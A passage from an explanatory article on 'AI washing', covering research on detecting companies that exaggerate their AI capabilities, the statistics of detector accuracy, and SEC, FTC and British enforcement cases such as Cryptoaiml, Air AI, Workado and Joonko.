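The measure of investment combines the share of a company's new patents that cover inventions rather than minor designs, the growth in its software and similar assets relative to revenue, and the share of its pay that goes to technical research staff. The rule flags a company for AI washing if it is in the top 30% of its industry for talk about AI and its investment over the next four quarters is no higher than the industry's median.

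The rule flagged 12.4% of company-quarters. This figure doesn't show how many companies exaggerate, although the paper presents it as a sign of how widespread AI washing is. If talk and investment were unrelated, the rule would flag 30% × 50%, or 15%, by chance. The actual figure is lower because companies that talked more about AI also tended to invest slightly more than others in their industry. The rule would flag some companies even in an industry where all of them were honest, because some are always in the top 30% for talk.

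Comparing each company with its own past is more informative. When a company talked more about AI, its investment didn't rise over the following year, and among companies that had trouble raising money, it fell slightly. On this evidence, investors have no reason to expect a company that suddenly starts talking about AI to invest more.

Talk did move share prices. In the week around an earnings announcement, a company whose talk was one standard deviation above average (roughly the top sixth of companies) had a return about 1.3 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, or about $13 million for a company worth $1 billion. Over 180 days, talk had no clear effect by itself, but among the companies that the rule flagged, each extra standard deviation of talk went with a return about 7 percentage points lower.

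Wen and Guo read this as investors discovering the exaggeration and selling. That is hard to establish because the rule flags companies based on their investment over the next four quarters, which overlap with the 180 days. If a company's main product failed, for example, its share price could fall and it could cut its research budget. The rule would then flag the company even though nobody had discovered anything about its AI. Investors also couldn't have used the flag at the time, since it depends on later spending.

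The same problem affects some of the findings on who buys and sells. Funds with high turnover bought more shares in the companies that talked most about AI. This result doesn't depend on the flag, and it fits the idea that some investors buy shares because of a story, planning to resell them. Long-term funds held fewer shares in the flagged companies that talked most, which could mean that they saw through the claims or avoided companies in decline.

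A more basic weakness of the investment measure is that most of it isn't about AI. A carmaker with new battery patents would score well. A company that rented Claude and used it for everything might own no relevant patents, employ few researchers and have little software on its books, so the rule could flag it for AI washing even if its revenue depended heavily on the model.

The best evidence in the paper comes from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Wen and Guo picked out companies that had talked a lot about AI but invested little in it before 2022. After the release, these companies' talk rose by 0.39 standard deviations relative to others in their industry, while their investment fell by 0.22. Companies chosen for being extreme usually drift back towards the average, so a move in the opposite direction is harder to dismiss as chance. Wen and Guo also report that the companies they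 flagged had been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse in earlier years, but showed no sign of a real business in either afterwards. They don't publish the numbers behind that result, but it's what one would expect if some managers adopt whichever label is in fashion.

### Checking claims against images and video

Counting words can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. Wen and Guo's other paper, on detection, tries to check the claims themselves. It covers 88,412 company-quarters from 4,892 Chinese companies between 2019 and mid-2025, with the text of reports, about 313,000 images and 48,700 hours of video. The detector works in five steps:

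1. It extracts specific claims about AI from a company's text, about 14 per company-quarter.
2. For each claim, it finds the five most relevant images or stretches of video.
3. It judges whether each of these supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. It compares the claims with 68 outside measures, covering patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.
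5. It combines the results into a risk score from 0 to 100.

In one case, a manufacturer announced that its AI system for finding defects was running on all 12 production lines with 99.7% accuracy. The company's own video showed a human inspector checking parts the system had flagged. The company had filed no AI patents in two years and advertised no AI jobs, and its research spending was among the lowest in its industry. The detector for exaggerated AI claims gave it a score of 87.3.

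The claim may well have been false, but this evidence doesn't prove it. A system can find defects accurately and still send suspect parts to a person, which is a normal quality check. The manufacturer could also have bought the whole system from a supplier and so needed no patents or AI engineers of its own.

On data from 2024 and 2025, 89.1% of the companies the detector flagged were labeled as AI-washing in the dataset, and it flagged 87.4% of all companies with that label. A simple word-count method scored 63% and 59%, respectively. The detector's results would be excellent if the labels were correct.

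The detector's weak point is its labels, which began with a rule that picked out companies in the top quarter for AI talk and the bottom quarter for investment. Six experts, including two former enforcement officers, then reviewed 6,000 of the candidates and 2,000 other cases. Since the detector also receives data on patents, hiring and research spending, part of its success may come from learning the rule that produced the labels.

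Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The rule reportedly picked out 21,847 candidates, almost a quarter of the dataset. That would mean nearly every company in the top quarter for talk was also in the bottom quarter for investment, but the same researchers found in their other paper that companies that talked more invested slightly more. The researchers also report that the detection paper's labels were 87.6% precise when compared with cases confirmed by China's securities regulator. But the paper has 10,972 positive labels and only 1,247 confirmed cases, so at most about 11% of the labels could have matched one. The researchers may have used a smaller sample, but the paper doesn't describe one.

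A trial with 14 analysts from two Chinese regulatory offices is better evidence of whether the tool is useful. Analysts who received the tool's reports found 28 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43% faster. The researchers found no significant increase in false accusations, but a trial this small could easily have missed one.

The researchers examined 400 of the detector's mistakes and found that 41% of the false alarms were young companies with ambitious plans and little to show yet. Of the cases it missed, 38% were companies that had made their diagrams and videos match their false claims. Companies that learn how such a detector works can presumably do more of this. Wen and Guo tested fake patents and fake job advertisements, and concluded that these made evasion more expensive but not impossible.

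### Why an accurate detector can still accuse the wrong companies

Even with perfect labels, a detector's accuracy on paper can give a misleading idea of how far to trust its accusations. Suppose 10% of companies exaggerate. A detector flags 80% of those that do (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Out of 1,000 companies:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
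|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that exaggerate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest companies | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged companies, or 47%, have exaggerated. The detector classifies 89% of all companies correctly, but most of the companies it flags are honest because honest companies outnumber exaggerating ones nine to one. If half of all companies exaggerated, 89% of the companies flagged by the same detector would be exaggerating.

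The published results for Wen and Guo's detector imply that it wrongly flags only about 1.5% of honest companies, assuming that 12.4% of the test cases were positive, as in the full dataset. That is a much lower rate than for the detector in the example. But the regulator confirmed violations in only 1.4% of company-quarters. If that were the true rate of exaggeration, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 45% of the companies it flagged would be exaggerating. The true rate is probably higher than 1.4%, since regulators don't catch everyone, but nobody knows by how much.

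A detector like this is therefore more useful for choosing which companies to investigate than for deciding which are guilty. If an investigator gave the 170 flagged companies a second test with the same error rates, but with errors unrelated to the first test's, it would flag 64 of the 80 that exaggerate and 9 of the 90 that don't. About 88% of the companies flagged twice would be guilty, but the two tests would have missed 36 of the original 100 that exaggerate. The second test has to use a different kind of evidence, such as the model bill or the log of who handled each task. If both tests count patents, an honest company that rents its model could fail both.

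## Scams sold on AI claims and what the law punishes

An investigator who confirms that a company exaggerated its AI still has to find a law the company broke. In the United States, that depends largely on whom it misled. The SEC protects people who buy shares and other investments, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects people and small businesses that buy products. The schemes they pursue differ in who loses the money and in how much any AI has to do with it:

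| Scheme | Who loses | How they lose the money | Is there a working model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trading platforms | Small investors | They deposit money for trades that never happen | Usually no sign of one |
| Offers of automated income | People starting or expanding a business | They pay in advance for tools, coaching or a licence to resell them | Perhaps, but they are paying for the promised income |
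| Products with invented performance figures | Customers | They pay for something that works much worse than advertised | Often |
| Startups that mislead their funders | Venture capital firms and other investors | They buy shares on the strength of false customers, sales or technology | Sometimes |

### Trading bots that never traded

On 29 September 2026, the SEC sued two supposed AI trading platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the Cryptoaiml complaint, which no court has yet tested. The people behind the platform allegedly ran WhatsApp groups in which they impersonated real professionals, including the president of the trading firm Citadel Securities, claimed that their AI-generated trading signals were 98% accurate, and promised to compensate investors for any loss. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked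 Investors, SEC Says* (2026), other members of the chats posed as fellow investors and posted about big gains.

Investors who opened accounts saw their balances grow, but the SEC alleges that no trading took place. When investors tried to withdraw money, the operators said the accounts were frozen and demanded payments to unlock them. More than 300 people lost about $12.5 million, an average of roughly $40,000 each. TSAI Pro offered to rent out AI bots that would trade for its customers, who lost more than $2.5 million.

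Investors would have learned little even from a true accuracy figure. If 98 trades each gain $1 and the other two each lose $60, the signals are 98% accurate, but the investor loses $22 overall.

Cryptoaiml also used official paperwork to look safe. It sent the SEC a Form D, a notice companies file when they sell investments without full registration, and then told investors that the SEC had certified the platform. Filing the notice does not mean the SEC has approved anything. The form named a director who, according to the complaint, does not appear to exist. An investor who looked up the filing would have found it and might have felt reassured.

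Similar cases have come up regularly. In December 2025, the SEC charged three crypto platforms and four investment clubs, including one called AI Wealth, with taking at least $14 million (SEC, 2025). In May 2026 it sued a Texas man, Nathan Fuller, over a $12.3 million scheme. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that he allegedly guaranteed profits of more than 100% in as little as 21 days from AI trading bots. Doubling $1,000 every 21 days would produce $131 million in just under a year, so anyone who could do it would have little need for investors.

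An investor can check offers like these without understanding machine learning, by looking up the firm's phone number independently and asking whether the adviser in the chat works there. A successful small withdrawal is weaker evidence, because a fraudster may pay it to attract a larger deposit.

### Air AI and the promise of income

Air AI sold what it called conversational AI and claimed it could replace customer service staff. It also sold business coaching, an "Access Card" for a bundle of support services, and licences to resell its services. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that some could make millions. Buyers often failed to recover what they had paid, and some lost as much as $250,000.

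Air AI typically promised to refund customers who didn't earn two or three times their investment within a set number of months, which made the offer look safe. The FTC alleged that the company rarely paid these refunds, and often delayed and then stopped replying.

The FTC accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services worked, but most of the case was about earnings and refunds. Even if the software had answered calls well, the earnings claims would still have been false. Many buyers were probably paying for the promised income, so under the removal test, a working model would not show that the revenue depended on it.

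In March 2026 Air AI and its owners agreed to a settlement that bans them from selling business opportunities. The FTC announced a judgment of $18 million but suspended nearly all of it because the defendants could not pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. Digital Policy Alert reports that the defendants had 60 days to pay, and that the suspension depends on their sworn statements about their finances. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* gives about $19 million as the amount Air AI collected. Some accounts report that figure as the customers' losses, but customers could have lost less if some of them earned money or got refunds.

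### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate on all types of text. The detector did contain a trained model, but according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), its training suited it only to academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53% of the time.

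An official quoted by the FTC said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. If the 53% covers only AI-written text, it doesn't show how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI-written. A detector that correctly identified 53% of AI text and 95% of human text would be right 74% of the time on an equal mix, still far below 98%.

The settlement required no payment. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and email customers about the case. Each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

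In another FTC case, the product apparently used no AI. CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" picked up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target ads. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and were reselling email lists at a large markup. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000.

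### Joonko

Joonko, a recruitment startup, said it used AI to help employers find job candidates from under-represented groups. In June 2024, the SEC accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million (SEC, 2024). She allegedly showed them invented testimonials and falsely claimed that Joonko had more than 100 customers, including Fortune 500 companies, and more than $1 million in revenue.

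Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day and put the investment at about $27 million, with $10 million invested in June 2021 and $17 million a year later. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*, an investor grew suspicious in 2023 and asked for bank statements. Raz allegedly emailed a forged one showing an average balance of more than $5 million, millions more than Joonko had, and allegedly sent purchase orders with forged signatures five days later. The investor was right to ask for these documents but needed to get them from someone other than Raz. The SEC says Raz admitted the forgeries when the investor confronted her that summer.

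The Joonko charges concern customers and sales, as at iLearningEngines and Kubient. Joonko filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. CTech's *Joonko to pay $500,000 to ex-CEO Ilit Raz* reports that the company later agreed to pay Raz $500,000 to settle their disputes, including her claim for $1.77 million in legal fees. The settlement did not end the fraud cases, and no verdict in them seems to have been reported.

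### What the SEC and the FTC have to show

Under American securities law, liability for a statement depends on whether it was false or misleading and whether it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important. If Ledgerleaf tells investors that its model handles 95% of invoices without help and the true figure is 94%, the error hardly matters. If the true figure is 10%, the company will need far more clerks as it grows, and an investor would want to know that. For most fraud charges, the SEC must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless, which roughly means that the speaker ignored an obvious risk that it was false.

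Some charges require proof only of negligence, or carelessness. In August 2026 the SEC brought and settled such a case against GenesisAI, a startup building a marketplace for AI products. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, although the marketplace stayed in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. It also advertised a customer waiting list that did not exist. The SEC alleged that the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, should have known the projections had no reasonable basis, but it did not have to prove that they actually knew.

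The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that affects her decision. It doesn't have to show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A seller also needs adequate evidence for a factual claim when it makes the claim, so a company that makes up an accuracy figure breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure.

It is less clear how much evidence is enough. Suppose Ledgerleaf tests its model on 50 invoices, gets 49 right, and advertises 98% accuracy. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. If all 50 were clean, typed invoices and most customers send photographs of crumpled ones, the test is an even weaker guide to the accuracy those customers will get. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing,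 but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

### Why a number is riskier than a boast

A court will usually dismiss a vague claim like "Our AI is transforming bookkeeping" as puffery. A regulator can test a precise claim like "Our AI reads 98% of invoices correctly", and a customer can rely on it when deciding whether to buy. A claim can be precise enough without a number. For example, a court let investors sue over Cruise's claim that the human was out of the loop.

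An accurate number can still mislead, as Presto's 95% could, because the company counted only help from restaurant staff. Both agencies consider how the audience would understand a statement, so a footnote defining "help" might not have been enough.

*“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) advises companies to separate what a product does now from what they are still developing, since a claim in the present tense needs evidence that already exists.

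These rules may push companies towards vague claims that don't help buyers, because a company that publishes a test result takes a legal risk that a rival can avoid by calling its product "revolutionary". The proposed Workado order included a partial remedy, requiring the company to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. A buyer could apply the same standard to any seller and ignore claims that come without a test.

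### The record so far

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used clients' data in machine-learning models that helped choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

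That September the FTC announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The FTC later settled with accessiBe, which had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the accessibility standards for disabled users. Among the better-known settlements, the amounts are:

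| Company | Year | Amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2024 | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay | 2025 | $193,000 |
| accessiBe | 2025 | $1,000,000 |
| Workado | 2025 | $0 |
| Air AI | 2026 | $50,000 |
| CMG Media and two partners | 2026 | $930,000 |
| GenesisAI's founder | 2026 | about $109,000 |

The total is about $2.7 million, less than the $3 million of his own shares that Nate's founder sold in a single month.

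DLA Piper counts thirteen AI-washing cases that the FTC filed between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses, so a company can't assume that the FTC will leave it alone because it sells only to businesses. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. Both counts can be right only if they use different definitions of AI washing.

Shareholders can also sue. They filed 7 AI-related class actions in American courts in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. No full count exists for 2026 yet, but Fleischaker wrote in August that shareholders had filed multiple AI-washing suits that year. Shareholders have to show more than the SEC does, including that the false statement caused their losses, and a suit over iLearningEngines failed partly on that point.

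### Britain

British law applies similar tests but lets the regulator act more directly. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide for itself that a company has misled consumers and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A British company with £10 million of turnover that sold consumers a detector like Workado's could be fined up to £1 million, although it could appeal to a court.

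The act covers only claims made to consumers. CMG's customers were small businesses, so in Britain they would have had to rely on older rules about misleading business advertising, which carry no such fine. It is too early to say how the act will work against AI claims, because the CMA's first investigations under the new powers, in November 2025, were about online pricing.

The British test for misleading investors is close to the American one. In Britain, knowingly or recklessly misleading someone into an investment is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

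### Small payments and untested rules

The most obvious objection to the American record is that the penalties are too small to deter anyone, because they can't make up for a low chance of being caught. Air AI's operators must pay $50,000, which is less than 0.3% of the judgment and a fifth of what a single customer could lose. GenesisAI's founder owes about 2% of what the company raised.

Larger fines would not always help. Air AI's operators could not pay the $18 million they already owed, so a $100 million judgment would have raised no more for customers. Banning them from selling business opportunities may protect more people. The SEC's suits against Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro name no individuals, and most of Cryptoaiml's money had left the country as cryptocurrency. A court can order such a company to repay everything, and its customers might still get nothing. In these cases, warning people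 before they deposit money would help more than a judgment. Prison, as in the Kubient case, is a stronger threat, but only to people the authorities can find.

The FTC's power to recover money is also limited. DLA Piper explains that when a company has broken only the general ban on deception, the agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue for money in federal court. It has a quicker route if the company broke a specific rule, such as its telemarketing rule. That helps explain why the Air AI case produced an $18 million judgment and the Workado case produced no monetary judgment.

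Another problem with settlements is that no judge decides whether the agency was right. A company may settle even when the agency's case is weak, because fighting it would cost more. Some defendants never appear in court. The SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) records that a court entered a default judgment against one of the WhatsApp investment clubs in April 2026. Nate's case may go to trial, but a verdict on whether its founder lied about an automation rate of nearly zero would offer little guidance on how much testing an honest company needs.

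### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people. The agency alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted an order that, according to Inside Privacy, barred it from selling a review generator for 20 years.

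The FTC cancelled that order in December 2025, after a change of government and a White House instruction to review orders that burdened AI innovation. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew its users were deceiving people. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024 and now chaired the agency, had argued that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn makers of pencils and printers.

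The pencil comparison is a little too generous because the tool, unlike a pencil, can invent details about a hotel the user never visited. But a person can also use the tool to draft an honest review and then correct it, and the FTC had no evidence of how many users did so.

The reversal matters less for AI washing than it may seem, because the FTC never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do, and the agency said in the new order that it will keep pursuing companies that exaggerate. Five months later it brought the CMG case, accusing the two smaller firms of supplying CMG with deceptive marketing material, which is a narrower use of the theory it had rejected in Rytr's case.

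The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit concludes more generally that companies can rely less on old settlements as a guide to the rules. By the firm's count, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. Rytr agreed both to the order and to its cancellation, so no court ruled on either reading of the law.

### Honest forecasts

Founders and their investors worry that broad enforcement would punish optimism. Nearly every startup forecasts sales of a product that is still in testing, and most of those forecasts are wrong. If a regulator can call a failed forecast negligent years later, cautious founders may stop forecasting while dishonest ones continue.

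Of these cases, GenesisAI gives the most support to the worry, because the SEC alleged carelessness, not lying. But along with its forecasts, the company claimed a waiting list that did not exist and "partnerships" that were not binding, and these were claims about the present. The case would have been more troubling if it had been based only on the $250 million projection.

Under a 1995 US law, shareholders generally can't win a suit over a listed company's forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. The law doesn't protect startups that raise money privately, and it doesn't limit suits by the SEC.

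Ledgerleaf's founder predicted that her model would handle 95% of invoices within a year, but it reached 60%. Her defense would therefore depend on her reasons for the forecast. If the rate had climbed from 20% to 50% in the six months before she made it, and she showed investors those figures and the kinds of invoice the model still couldn't handle, she was optimistic but hardly careless. If the rate had been stuck at 50% for a year and she left that out, investors could fairly say that the forecast misled them, even if she believed it.
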